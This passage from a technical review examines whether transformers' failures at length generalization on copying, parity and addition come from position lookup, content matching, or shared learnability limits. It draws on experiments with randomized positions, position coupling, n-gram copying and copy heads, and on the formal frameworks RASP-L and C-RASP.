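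For addition, Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOMZ-560M on numbers of 5 to 10 digits and tested it on up to 14. The model wrote the sum from the units upwards and then reversed it. Putting the same anchor before digits in the same column helped it choose the right digits to add, and padding the shorter number with zeros simplified the format further. The result is consistent with the parity result but covers a much smaller range. The longest test was 1.4 times the longest training length, compared with three times for parity.

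### Do copying and arithmetic respond to the same repairs?

If a faulty lookup causes both copying and arithmetic to fail, repairing the lookup should improve both. The main experiments on this are from 2023 and 2024 and used small transformers trained from scratch.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared position encodings rather than repairs. NoPE and the relative bias from the language model T5, which adds a learned number to each attention score according to distance, did best overall. They led on both the group of tasks containing copying and reversal and the group containing addition and parity. A common cause would produce this pattern, but the shared ranking does not show that copying and addition fail at the same length. The success of T5's bias also probably does not come from precise position lookup.

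T5's bias has a separate number for each short distance but groups longer distances together. With the original T5 settings, every distance from 40 to 45 shares one number. The bias therefore cannot make a model prefer the token 40 places back over the one 41 places back, which a forward copy of 40 tokens requires. The model must have found the token in some other way. In one version of the copy task, the tokens were drawn at random from the model's vocabulary and would rarely have repeated, so content lookup is an obvious candidate.

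Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that scratchpads improved length generalization only for addition, regardless of the encoding or the scratchpad's format. The parity result fits the position-lookup view, because writing out intermediate steps doesn't help the model find the current bit. But the view doesn't explain why scratchpads help with addition, where the model must also find the right digits at each step.

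#### Randomized positions

In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tried to directly repair one part of position lookup, the unfamiliar position values that longer inputs bring. For each training batch, they chose random positions from 1 to 2,048 and assigned them to the tokens in increasing order. A four-token input might have positions 12, 310, 977 and 1,850. Over the course of training, the model was therefore trained on positions across the whole range, even though its inputs had at most 40 tokens.

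They trained 6,000 models on 15 tasks and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Randomizing the positions raised average accuracy by 12 percentage points. The table shows nine of the tasks, using a relative encoding with ordinary and with randomized positions. Guessing gives 50% on each. The figures are for the best of 30 training runs, so they show what the models could learn rather than what they usually learned.

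| Task | Ordinary positions | Randomized positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing token in a duplicated string | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a string | 58.3 | 95.1 |
| Duplicate a string | 51.7 | 75.1 |
| Write the tokens at odd positions, then the rest | 52.7 | 69.3 |
| Binary addition | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Square root | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Parity | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Binary multiplication | 52.2 | 50.1 |
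| Decide whether a string has an even number of unequal neighbouring pairs | 96.4 | 100.0 |

The duplication result is unusually informative about position because these models computed all their output tokens at once. They had no earlier output to match against the source, so they had to work out which input token belonged in each output slot. They did barely better than chance with ordinary positions. Randomized positions helped considerably, but the models still made many errors.

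Binary addition also improved, but by less than half as much as duplication, which is roughly what we would expect if unseen positions were one obstacle among several. Accuracy on multiplication and square roots stayed close to chance, which suggests that other obstacles remain for these tasks. The experiment does not show whether those obstacles lie in the computation or in a more complicated pattern of reading.

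Parity's failure to improve is not strong evidence against Ebrahimi and colleagues. The models answered without a scratchpad, and the order of the bits does not affect parity, so this version of the task needs no position lookup. Ruoss and colleagues present unseen positions as only one reason for poor length generalization. They also mention that attention becomes less sharply focused on longer inputs.

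*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) extends the idea to positions that are not whole numbers. It draws positions at random from a continuous range and combines them with sinusoidal encodings, RoPE and ALiBi. It reports better results on length generalization tasks and commonsense benchmarks.

#### Position coupling

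The closest match between repairs to copying and repairs to arithmetic comes from Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*. Position coupling gives the same position number to tokens that belong together, instead of a different one to each token. For addition, these are the digits in the same column. With the shorter number padded with zeros and the answer written from the units upwards, 653 + 49 looks like this:

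| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Second number | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Answer | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared position number | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The equals sign has the number 9, so when the model is about to write the units digit, it needs the tokens numbered 8. After writing the units digit, it looks for the tokens numbered 7 to get the tens. The required position number is one less than that of the last token, regardless of the column or the length of the operands.

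The same trick works for copying and reversal when each input token shares a position number with its counterpart in the output. The next input token to output is then always one position number above the current token in copying and one below it in reversal. Without shared numbers, that distance varies with length or with the output step.

Models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits could then add numbers of up to 200 digits, with a median exact-match accuracy above 95%. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70 digits, and up to 20 was enough for 135. In this comparison, Cho and colleagues used validation data from 200-digit additions to choose which version of each model to keep, so long examples influenced model selection but not training.

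On copying and reversal, models trained with position coupling on strings of up to 40 digits had nearly perfect accuracy at every length tested, up to 300 digits. Models with no positional encoding (NoPE) or ordinary absolute positions failed as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. The strings used only the ten digits, so tokens repeated often. A one-layer model succeeded with position coupling, and a standard induction head needs two layers, so the model was probably not copying by matching the preceding text.

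The absolute-position models in these comparisons started numbering positions at a random point in each training example, so all the position vectors got some training. They still failed at addition, copying and reversal. The model therefore needed both trained position vectors and a rule connecting the current output to the right input, and coupling made that rule the same at every step.

*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) reached a similar result with Abacus embeddings, which help the model line up digits of the same significance. During training, the numbering started at a random offset so that the model was also trained on higher positions. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, models could add numbers of 100 or more digits. The method cannot go beyond the positions those offsets cover, and position coupling has a similar limit.

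Cho and colleagues have since extended coupling to sums with a varying number of terms, and to multiplication in which both numbers vary in length. These extensions still require a person to know which tokens belong together, and that is harder to specify for ordinary language.

### Anchors without pretraining

When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained BLOOMZ-560M on parity from random initial weights, anchors no longer helped with longer strings, even with twice as many passes through the data. This counts against a strong version of their view, that transformers do content lookup naturally and only find position lookup difficult, because anchors should then have worked without pretraining.

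Their own explanation is that, to use an anchor, the model must find the matching anchor anywhere in the input and then read the token beside it. They suggest that reading the neighbouring token may still work on longer inputs only because the model learned it from natural language. In that case, content lookup with anchors depends on a small position lookup, as an induction head does.

Other experiments suggest that language pretraining isn't always necessary. Veitsman and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to return the token after a unique query, which is the operation an anchor requires, and the models could still do it on strings longer than those in training. Cho and colleagues trained six-layer models from scratch to add numbers of up to 30 digits. Matching index markers helped these models add numbers of up to 50 digits, but the models failed completely at 70 digits.

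The learning rate may be part of the problem. Ebrahimi and colleagues list one rate for parity, 0.000001, and don't mention a different one for training from scratch. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained from random weights, but at a rate 30 times higher. A rate that suits small adjustments to a pretrained model may be too low for a new model to learn both the position lookup and the task.

The fine-tuning results still show that these pretrained models could do parity once they had labels to match. But given the failure without pretraining, they don't show that transformers in general learn content lookup more readily than position lookup.

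### Repairs that also simplify the procedure

A repair that makes tokens easier to find can also succeed because it makes the rest of the task easier. Interleaving may do this, because it reduces parity to a rule about the last two tokens, which have only four possible combinations. The standard scratchpad requires the same XOR, but the model also has to learn which of the many earlier bits to use, and someone could reasonably call that choice part of the algorithm.

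Anchors are better evidence because the model still receives the whole string and has to choose a bit from it. The non-aligned version has the same number of tokens and the same XOR, and differs only in whether the anchors match. Since one version succeeded and the other failed, the difference must come from the matching, so the objection is weak for parity.

The objection that position aids supply part of the algorithm is stronger for addition. Children learn to line up the columns as part of the method, and both anchors and position coupling do this step for the model. Whether the step counts as lookup or procedure is partly a matter of definition. A person who assigns the shared position numbers has already worked out which digits to combine, and the model only has to learn what to do with them.

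Position numbers make the relevant tokens easy to find, but the model still has to learn in training how to infer a carry from those tokens. Cho and colleagues examined a one-layer model with two attention heads and found that one head read the two digits needed for the sum in the current column, while the other read three tokens in the previous column to detect a carry. In the example above, the tens digits are 5 and 4, which add up to 9 and would not produce a carry on their own. But the model has already written 0 in the tens column, so the total there must have been 10, and the model needs to add 1 to the hundreds.

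Changing the number format affected length generalization even when the coupling was kept, so this remaining work matters too. One-layer models were nearly perfect on longer sums when the numbers were padded with zeros and either the answer or every number was written with the units digit first. Without any reversal, they made some mistakes even at the training lengths. Six-layer models did better than one-layer models when the format had neither padding nor reversal. Cho and colleagues suggest that these formats require a more complicated algorithm, which larger models can learn more easily.

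Multiplication is a clearer example. Cho and colleagues coupled the digits for multiplying a long number by a two-digit one, and a one-layer model failed even on the lengths in its training data. Models with two or more layers learned the task and generalized to longer numbers. Each digit of the answer can depend on several digits of the input, but coupling links it to at most two, so the extra layer may have helped gather digits as well as do the arithmetic. Either way, a model can fail because it has too few layers, even when it has the position numbers it needs for a longer input.

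## The view that copying tests content matching rather than position

If a model copies by matching its recent output to the source, success at copying 40 bits is weak evidence that it could find the 40th bit when computing a running parity, where it has nothing to match. Faulty position lookup would still be a possible cause of the parity failure.

A proof that small transformers can copy by matching content supports this view, as do experiments in which trained models behaved as if they copied this way. The experiments also suggest that the training text affects whether a model relies on content or position.

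### A two-layer transformer that copies by matching

*Repeat After Me* explicitly constructs a transformer that copies by matching n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. For each source token, the transformer stores the token as a value and a representation of the $n$ tokens before it as the key. At each output step, it turns the last $n$ tokens it wrote into a query, finds the matching key, and writes the value stored with it. The paper calls this hash-based copying because each key is a single vector that represents a whole n-gram.

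The first layer has to collect the $n$ tokens for each key. It does so with a modified form of ALiBi called Hard-ALiBi, which replaces the gradual distance penalty with a cutoff. Some heads see only a fixed number of recent tokens, and the others see everything and have no positional encoding. Suppose one head averages the vectors of the last three tokens and another averages the last two. The model can then recover the token two places back by subtraction:

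$$3\cdot\frac{x_i+x_{i-1}+x_{i-2}}{3}-2\cdot\frac{x_i+x_{i-1}}{2}=x_{i-2}$$

Heads with windows of 1 to $n+1$ tokens are enough to recover each of the $n$ tokens before the current one.

The second layer needs only one head without positional encoding, which compares the query with every key. A complete match scores $n$, and every other key scores lower by at least a fixed margin, so multiplying the scores by a large enough constant puts nearly all the attention on the match.

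The model has nothing to match until it has written $n$ tokens, so the construction finds these first tokens by position, pairing the first source token with the first output token, the second with the second, and so on. Copying by content therefore still involves some position lookup, both here and in the first layer, but the model only has to count up to about $n$, however long the string is.

Here is the procedure with $n=2$ on the string `m k t m r`, after the model has written the first two tokens.

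| Written so far | Last two tokens | Where they occur in the source | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `m k` | `m k` | once, before `t` | `t` |
| `m k t` | `k t` | once, before `m` | `m` |
| `m k t m` | `t m` | once, before `r` | `r` |

The letter `m` occurs twice, but this causes no trouble because no pair of letters repeats. In `m k t m k r`, however, the pair `m k` occurs twice, before `t` and before `r`. Both keys match the query equally well, so attention splits evenly between them.

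If the model always chose the first match, it would write `m k t m k` correctly and then write `t` instead of `r`. The pairs `k t` and `t m` would then lead it back to `m k`, and it would repeat `m k t` indefinitely. If it always chose the last match, it would write `r` as its third token and skip half the string. Matching on three tokens solves the problem, since `t m k` occurs only once. A position lookup would read the sixth token correctly without matching any tokens.

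### How long the match has to be

For any $n$, the proof shows that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of $2n$ to $D^n$ tokens with an error below the probability that some n-gram occurs twice. Here $D$ is the number of tokens in the alphabet. The upper limit exists because there are only $D^n$ different n-grams, so a much longer string would have to repeat one. The model's width, meaning the number of entries in its internal vectors, must be proportional to $n\log D$, so the length it can handle grows exponentially with width.

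In a uniformly random string of $L$ tokens, the probability of a repeated n-gram is less than

$$L^2D^{-n}$$

This bound reaches one when $n=2\log_D L$, which is a rough estimate of how many tokens a model must match to identify its place in random text.

| Alphabet | String of 50 tokens | String of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 26 letters | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 digits | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 2 bits | 11.3 | 19.9 |

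When the string becomes 20 times longer, the model must match only about two more tokens if they are letters, but nearly nine more if they are bits, and the binary match is already long for a 50-token string. A model trained on short binary strings could learn to match enough bits for those strings but too few for longer ones. Its copying would then get worse with length even though it never looked up a token by a distant position.

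Two limits of the theorem matter for interpreting probes. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will reach them. It also covers only the first $L$ tokens the model outputs, so it doesn't guarantee that the model stops at the right point.

### Copying up to 1,000 letters after training on 50

To see what transformers learn in practice, the researchers trained models with about 160 million parameters on strings of random letters and scored whole strings. Every model copied perfectly at the training lengths. On longer strings, the Hard-ALiBi model's copying stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. The ALiBi and NoPE models did less well, and the RoPE model did far worse than either.

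This ranking is easy to explain if the models copy by content. RoPE makes every attention score depend on distance, so a matching n-gram at an unfamiliar distance can get a different score than it would have in training. NoPE does not add this dependence. The best Hard-ALiBi model had six heads with short windows and ten with no positional encoding. It copied best even though its encoding distinguished only the most recent positions. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a transformer can work out absolute positions without an encoding.

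In a more direct test, the researchers took random strings and replaced one n-gram with a copy of another from the same string, usually followed by a different letter. The Hard-ALiBi model's accuracy changed little when the repeat had up to four letters, but began to fall when it had five or more. A model that looked up letters by position would have been equally accurate in every case. The result suggests that this model found its place by matching about five letters.

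A five-letter match also explains why the model did so well at 1,000 letters. At the training limit of 50, only about one random string in 400 contains a repeated four-letter sequence, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn a longer match. At 1,000 letters, about two-thirds of strings contain a repeated four-letter sequence, but only about 4% contain a repeated five-letter one. The researchers calculated the accuracy of a perfect five-letter matcher at each length and found it was close to the model's.

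The number five may come partly from the architecture. In the construction, matching on five tokens takes heads with windows of one to six tokens, and the best model had exactly six such heads. But the model also had twelve layers, so it could have combined several windows to cover a longer stretch.

This is good evidence about the Hard-ALiBi model, but the researchers designed its encoding for copying by content and ran the repeat test only on that model. The NoPE and RoPE models may have copied differently.

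### Looking up an n-gram or a name

*Repeat After Me* also tests the lookup without requiring a full copy. The model receives a string followed by an n-gram from it and must return the tokens that follow that n-gram in the string. Transformers trained on strings of up to 30 tokens lost only a little accuracy on strings of 100 tokens.

When the n-gram came before the string, the NoPE and ALiBi transformers did worse than the Hard-ALiBi transformer. The researchers suggest that these encodings make matching harder over long distances. Input order therefore affects content lookup as well as position lookup, as it did in the indexing experiments by Kozachinskiy and colleagues.

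Among pretrained models, they compared Pythia transformers with Mamba, which compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. Each model read an invented phone book, two worked examples and a question asking for one person's number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion.

This shows an advantage of keeping the whole input available, but the model could find every number by matching a name. The experiment did not test lookup by position, such as asking for the 40th number in the book, and a model could be excellent at finding numbers by name but poor at finding them by position.

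The copying test for pretrained models also favoured content lookup. The prompt contained two copies of a passage followed by the passage's first word, and the model had to complete the third copy. The model could match that first word, so it did not have to locate the beginning of the passage.

### Content against position in a rule-based chatbot

In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) compared copying by content with copying by position. They trained transformers to imitate ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that matches the user's input to a template and reuses parts of that input in its reply. For example, ELIZA answers "It seems like you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?", copying "hate" from the input.

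The training conversations used random letters in place of words. Once a model has identified the right template, it has to copy one or more segments of the input into its reply. It could do this with an induction head that matches the last few letters. Or it could count the letters it has copied so far, add that count to the segment's starting position, and read the letter there.

These mechanisms should fail under different conditions. Repeated n-grams should disrupt an induction head but not affect counting. Longer segments should disrupt counting, because the model in Friedman and colleagues' construction converts counts into positions with a fixed-size lookup table. A model that learned such a table would have no entry for a count it had not seen in training.

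To vary repetition, they drew the letters of each segment from a distribution controlled by a parameter $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small, a few letters make up most of the segment and n-grams often recur, while a large $\alpha$ makes all 26 letters about equally likely. They trained eight-layer models without positional encoding on segments of up to 20 letters at four levels of repetition, and tested each model on all four levels.

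The model trained with the least repetition, at $\alpha=100$, did well on similar text but much worse on repetitive text. This is the failure we would expect from an induction head. The model trained with the most repetition, at $\alpha=0.01$, did poorly on more varied text. The model trained with moderate repetition, at $\alpha=0.1$, did best across the four levels.

Friedman and colleagues then looked at attention in the last layer. Suppose a model has just written `t m k` and should next copy the fifth letter of the input. They compared the average attention scores, before the softmax, for two kinds of letters taken from other inputs: letters that came after `t m k` but were not in fifth place, and letters in fifth place that came after different letters. They repeated this for matches of different lengths.

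Models trained at $\alpha=1$ or above scored letters with matching content higher than letters in the right position once the match was at least three letters long. All the models gave higher scores to longer matches, but only the one trained at $\alpha=0.1$ still scored the right position higher at the longest match tested. That model also handled different amounts of repetition best.

The accuracy results are stronger evidence than the attention scores. The scores are averaged over all twelve heads in the layer, including any that take no part in copying, and the paper reverses the sign convention between its averaged and per-head plots. Friedman and colleagues also did not disable any heads to see whether copying failed.

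They also did not properly test the prediction about longer segments. In their main experiment, accuracy fell as the number of letters to copy increased, but the lengths stayed within the training range. A longer segment gives any mechanism more chances to make an error and, if it is random, is also more likely to contain a repeated n-gram. The study therefore supports the prediction about content lookup but leaves the one about position lookup largely open.

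Even so, the result weakens the claim that copying always tests content matching. The architecture was the same in every case, and moderate repetition in training appears to have shifted a model towards using position. In a clearer example, Cho and colleagues' one-layer model copied strings of repeated digits with the help of shared position numbers. What a copying probe measures depends on the position encoding and the training text.

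### A language model with a separate copying head

If copying and keyed retrieval both work by content matching, improving one should improve the other. Godey and Artzi provide some relevant evidence in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026). They trained language models from scratch with and without a component that copies tokens directly from the context.

A language model normally predicts the next token by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. The added copying head instead gives a score to every position in the context. It forms a query from the model's current internal state and a key from its state at each earlier token, and it compares them by dot product, as in attention. The softmax of these scores gives each earlier position $\tau$ a weight $\alpha_t(\tau)$. The final probability of a token $v$ combines the two predictions:

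$$p(v)=(1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(v)+\lambda_t\sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau=v}\alpha_t(\tau)$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction, $x_\tau$ is the token at position $\tau$, and $\lambda_t$ determines how much the model copies at step $t$. The model sets $\lambda_t$ by predicting whether to copy, and can fall back on the ordinary prediction if nothing in the context fits. It learns this from next-token prediction, without labels for what to copy.

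The scoring formula has no term for position. The head can use position only to the extent that the model's internal states already contain it, so it selects mainly by content.

Godey and Artzi tested needle retrieval by hiding a sentence with a seven-digit "magic number" in filler text and asking the models for the number. The models had 1.7 billion parameters, were trained on contexts of 4,096 tokens, and were tested on contexts of about 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over all test lengths and all positions of the sentence.

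| Attention in the main model | Without copying head | With copying head |
|---|---|---|
| Last 256 tokens only | 14.3% | 99.4% |
| Some layers limited to 256 tokens, others unlimited | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| Unlimited in every layer | 49.7% | 54.8% |

The result for the 256-token window is the most informative because the main model could not retrieve the number from outside that window. Without the copying head, the model found the number only when it was among the last 256 tokens. With the head, it succeeded almost everywhere, even at 16 times the training length, so the head must have retrieved the number.

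The head raised the accuracy of the model with unlimited attention from 48% to 84% at about 8,000 tokens, but the model failed completely from 16,000 tokens onwards with or without the head. The head takes its queries and keys from the main model's internal states, and it probably cannot find a good match once those states become unreliable.

The copying head also improved plain copying. On random token sequences that occurred twice, models with unlimited or mixed attention predicted the second occurrence almost perfectly when they had the head. Without it, their predictions got worse as the sequences got longer. The models with the head also had fewer induction heads. When the two occurrences totaled 128 tokens, they had 4, compared with 13 to 15 in models without it.

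These results show that one content-matching mechanism can do both copying and keyed retrieval, but not that an ordinary transformer uses the same mechanism for both.

The benefits did not extend to the hardest forms of keyed retrieval. In a benchmark with contexts of about 4,000 tokens, the model with the 256-token window and the copying head found single needles 99% to 100% of the time in the two easiest tests, but scored only 3% and 7% on the two hardest tests with several competing keys. The model with unlimited attention and the copying head scored 4% and 8% on those hardest tests. Choosing the right key among competitors seems to require something that good copying does not provide.

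The other reason is that Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gains to better training of the whole model. They argue that the ordinary output layer passes back only a small part of the training signal because the vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of the model's internal vectors. The copying head gives the signal another route. When they stopped the signal from passing through the head to the main model, most of the benefit disappeared. Byte-level models, whose vocabulary is small enough to avoid the problem, did not benefit from the head. Copying and retrieval may therefore have improved together because training improved the states that both rely on.

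One of their experiments shows that copying can fail for reasons unrelated to lookup. They trained 135-million-parameter models on sequences that repeat a single symbol, so every earlier token is correct to copy. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy, while the model with the copying head solved the task. This failure is unlikely to affect probes that use letters or bits, but it matters for very large vocabularies.

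### Random text is a weak test of position

Researchers often use random strings for copying probes because a model cannot predict them from its knowledge of language. But content lookup also works best on random strings from a large alphabet. In about 96% of random 40-letter strings, no three-letter sequence repeats, so matching three letters identifies a unique place. Copying is easier still when no token repeats. A model can pass either test at 40 tokens without being able to find the 30th token by its position.

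A better test of position uses text in which lookup by content and lookup by position give different answers. The repeated n-grams in *Repeat After Me* do this if the repeat is at least as long as the sequence the model matches on and different tokens follow the two occurrences. If the model wrongly writes the token that follows the other occurrence and continues from there, it is probably matching content. If it writes a neighbour of the correct token, it may have miscounted. Repetition of this kind may also contribute to the copying failures that Wen and colleagues found in frontier models.

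Another option is to keep the length fixed and reduce the alphabet. Copying 40 letters and copying 40 bits require looking back the same distances, but the bits are much harder to locate by content. A model that copies the letters well and the bits badly probably relies on matching. If a model copies both equally well, position lookup becomes more plausible, although the model could still be matching a very long string.

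Repetition in the training data can change which lookup a model learns, as in the chatbot experiments. If only the test is repetitive, it can reveal which lookup the model has already learned.

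## The view that lookup and algorithm meet the same limits on learning

A third view treats copying as an algorithm like any other, whereas the first two use it to test reading separately from computing. To copy a string, a model has to track how far it has got, find the next token and recognize the end, using rules that still work on longer strings. Addition and parity need such rules too. If training on short examples tends not to produce certain kinds of rule, copying and parity can both fail on longer inputs without a fault in any separate lookup mechanism.

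The main support for this view comes from C-RASP and an earlier, closely related theory. Both classify copying as easy to generalize to longer inputs when every token is different, but as hard, like addition, when tokens repeat.

### Copying in RASP-L

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) starts from RASP, a programming language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. A RASP program can apply a function to every token and can select and average earlier tokens, as attention does. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou and colleagues then restricted RASP to operations they expected transformers to learn, and named the result RASP-L.

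RASP-L's most important restriction is on what a program can do with positions. It can check whether one position comes before another and can step to the next or previous position, but it cannot do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving one. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that position vectors trained to support such arithmetic on 20 tokens would probably not support it on 50.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs. It is based on the intuition that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the data. Zhou and colleagues offer the conjecture as a way to predict results, and do not claim that a trained model contains the program.

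They tested the conjecture by training transformers from scratch, with learned absolute positions, on seven tasks. Four have short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent token, sorting, and copying unique tokens. They could not write short programs for addition, parity, or copying strings made of only two different tokens. The results matched this division. Models trained to copy up to 40 unique tokens copied 50 perfectly, but copying with only two different tokens did not extend to longer strings. Accuracy on addition and parity was no better than chance once the input was five tokens longer than any in training.

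An induction head is enough to copy unique tokens. When tokens repeat, the model needs arithmetic on positions. Addition needs it too, because the model has to find the two digits in the current column. Computing parity in a single token is hard for a different reason, which is that the model has to process the whole string in one pass.

### Index hints and the order of the carry

To make addition easier, Zhou and colleagues added index hints, tokens that label the columns. With these hints and the answer written units first, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes `a 5 b 4 + a 3 b 7 > b 1 a 9`. To fill column `b`, the model finds the two earlier `b`s and reads the digits after them, so it needs no arithmetic on positions.

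The test used 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry, such as 381 + 619 at three digits. With hints, most runs that wrote the units digit first were perfect once training included sums of more than 40 digits, but no model that wrote the leading digit first generalized. To write the leading digit first, a model must already have worked out whether a carry will arrive through all the remaining columns.

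Both formats had the same hints, so help finding the columns was not enough. The training data was at least part of the cause. In sums of random numbers, carries rarely run far, so a model can do well without learning to follow a long one. When Zhou and colleagues trained models on sums with carries of every length in equal proportion, the largest-first format generalized too.

For parity, they combined hints with a scratchpad that lists only the 1s. The input `a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0` gives `+ c - d +`, where `+` means even and `-` means odd. Some models trained on up to 30 bits were perfect at 50 bits, as were all models trained on up to 40. These models had no language pretraining. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a parity model from random weights, but found that anchors did not help it. However, the two studies used different scratchpads, and going from 40 bits to 50 is a small extension.

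A scratchpad can also make generalization worse. For the task of finding the most frequent token, Zhou and colleagues tried a scratchpad that seems natural to people but requires a longer RASP-L program than the answer alone. It lowered accuracy on the final answer. With a scratchpad, the model also has to learn to write out the intermediate steps.

One weakness of RASP-L as a theory is that failing to find a short program does not show that none exists, and the language was not defined precisely enough to prove that none does.

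### What C-RASP guarantees

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, put these predictions on a firmer footing with an extended version of C-RASP, the language based on counting. Its central operation is

$$C(i)=\#\,[\,j\le i,\ \psi(i,j)\,]\;P(j)$$

This counts the positions $j$, up to the current position $i$, where the statement $P$ is true and $j$ has the relation $\psi$ to $i$. A program can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false statements. For example, it can check whether an `a` ever comes directly before a `b` by marking every `b` that has an `a` one place before it, then checking whether the number of marks is at least one.

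The relation $\psi$ can depend only on the distance between the two positions, and only within a fixed range. It can express "one place back" or "three places back", but not "as many places back as the string is long", which a forward copy or a running parity needs if the model looks tokens up by position. Programs can also use repeating patterns of positions, such as odd and even.

The guarantee concerns an idealized learner. For each length $n$, it chooses a transformer that gives the right output on every input up to length $n/2$ and is close to the simplest one that does so. More layers, more heads, higher precision and larger weights make a transformer less simple, and so does attention between distant tokens that depends on position alone. Huang and colleagues proved that if a task has a C-RASP program, then once $n$ is large enough, every transformer this learner chooses is also correct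 on all inputs up to length $n$.

The proof covers learned absolute positions, as long as the model does the task the same way wherever the input starts. It also covers NoPE, but then the program cannot use positions. It does not cover RoPE or ALiBi. It gives no estimate of how large $n$ has to be, and it does not show that ordinary training on a sample of inputs behaves like the idealized learner. Unlike standard transformers, the model in the proof multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which helps keep attention sharp on long inputs.

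Huang and colleagues proved that no model of bounded complexity, as defined for their idealized learner, can copy strings with repeated tokens or do addition at every length. As inputs grow, the transformers this learner chooses must have more layers, more heads, higher precision or larger weights. The evidence that a particular model trained on inputs of 50 tokens will fail at 100 is experimental, since the proof does not establish this.

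Huang and colleagues trained models on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. They found a C-RASP program for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. Models generalized only on the 13 languages with a program, and the algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. Poor settings are unlikely to explain the failures, because model sizes and training settings were chosen partly by accuracy at lengths 51 to 100. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account its authors know of, but notes that several problems remain.

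### Why repeated tokens rule out a program

A simple program can copy a sequence of unique tokens the way an induction head does. For every pair of tokens, it counts how often the second has come directly after the first. It then writes the token that has followed the current one before. If the model is copying `4 7 9 8` and has just written 7, the next token is 9, because only 9 has followed 7.

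In `4 7 4 4`, both a 7 and a 4 have followed a 4, so counting what followed a 4 does not determine the next token. A program could match longer stretches, as the n-gram hashing in *Repeat After Me* does. But a given program matches stretches of a fixed length, and longer strings can contain repeats longer than that.

To show that no other program works either, Huang and colleagues asked how much information can pass from the first half of an input to the second. A C-RASP program retains information about the first half only in its counts, apart from the last few positions. Suppose a program keeps ten counts while reading 100 bits. Each count is between 0 and 100, so there are at most $101^{10}$ combinations, or about $10^{20}$. There are about $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits, so many strings must leave the same counts, and the program would write the same copy for all of them.

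This argument rules out a single program that works at every length, but it does not rule out copying at 40 bits, where the same ten counts have about $10^{16}$ combinations for only $10^{12}$ strings.

Addition has the same problem. Adding zero to a number copies it, so a program that could add numbers of any length could also copy digit strings of any length, which no program can do.

The argument also applies to the standard parity scratchpad. A running parity differs from the previous one exactly when the current bit is 1, so the running parities determine every bit of the input. For example, only `1 1 0 1 0` gives `1 0 0 1 1`. A C-RASP program that could write the running parities of any string would therefore have to retain as much information as one that could copy any string. This is good support for the third view, because copying and computing running parities meet the same limit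 without either failure causing the other.

The limit applies to programs that must handle every string correctly, but most experiments test random strings. A C-RASP program that matches five tokens at a time, as the best model in *Repeat After Me* seemed to do, would copy most long strings of random letters but few long strings of random bits.

### First and last occurrences

Veitsman and colleagues used C-RASP to classify their retrieval and copying probes. First-occurrence retrieval and retrieval next to a unique query have C-RASP programs, but last-occurrence retrieval does not. Retrieval to the left is in the same class as retrieval to the right, and the same is true of backward and forward copying.

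The difference between first and last arises because these transformers cannot look ahead. At each position, a program can check whether the same token has occurred before, so it can mark first occurrences as it reads, but it cannot mark last occurrences because another may follow. By the end of the string it has processed every occurrence, but its counts mostly record how often things happened, not in what order. This is only the intuition. The proof uses a simple formal language for which Huang and colleagues had shown that no program exists.

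Retrieving from the last occurrence is equivalent to the flip-flop task, which Liu, Ash and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model reads a series of instructions to write or ignore a bit, then must return the bit written most recently. After "write 1, ignore 0, write 0, ignore 1", the answer is 0. Recurrent networks solve this easily, but transformers occasionally make errors. The task is almost entirely lookup, but the model has to find the latest of several matches, however far back it is, so neither an unfamiliar distance nor an ambiguous query alone explains the difficulty.

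Veitsman and colleagues tested whether pretraining removes these limits by fine-tuning GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with learned absolute positions, on each task separately. Training inputs had up to 100 tokens and test inputs had 101 to 200. For copying, these lengths include both the string and its copy, so the longest training strings had about 50 tokens. The model was perfect on the test inputs for all six tasks that have a program, and less accurate for all four that do not. The results include only runs in which the training loss reached zero, so the errors are not due to a failure to learn the training data.

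### Pretrained models without fine-tuning

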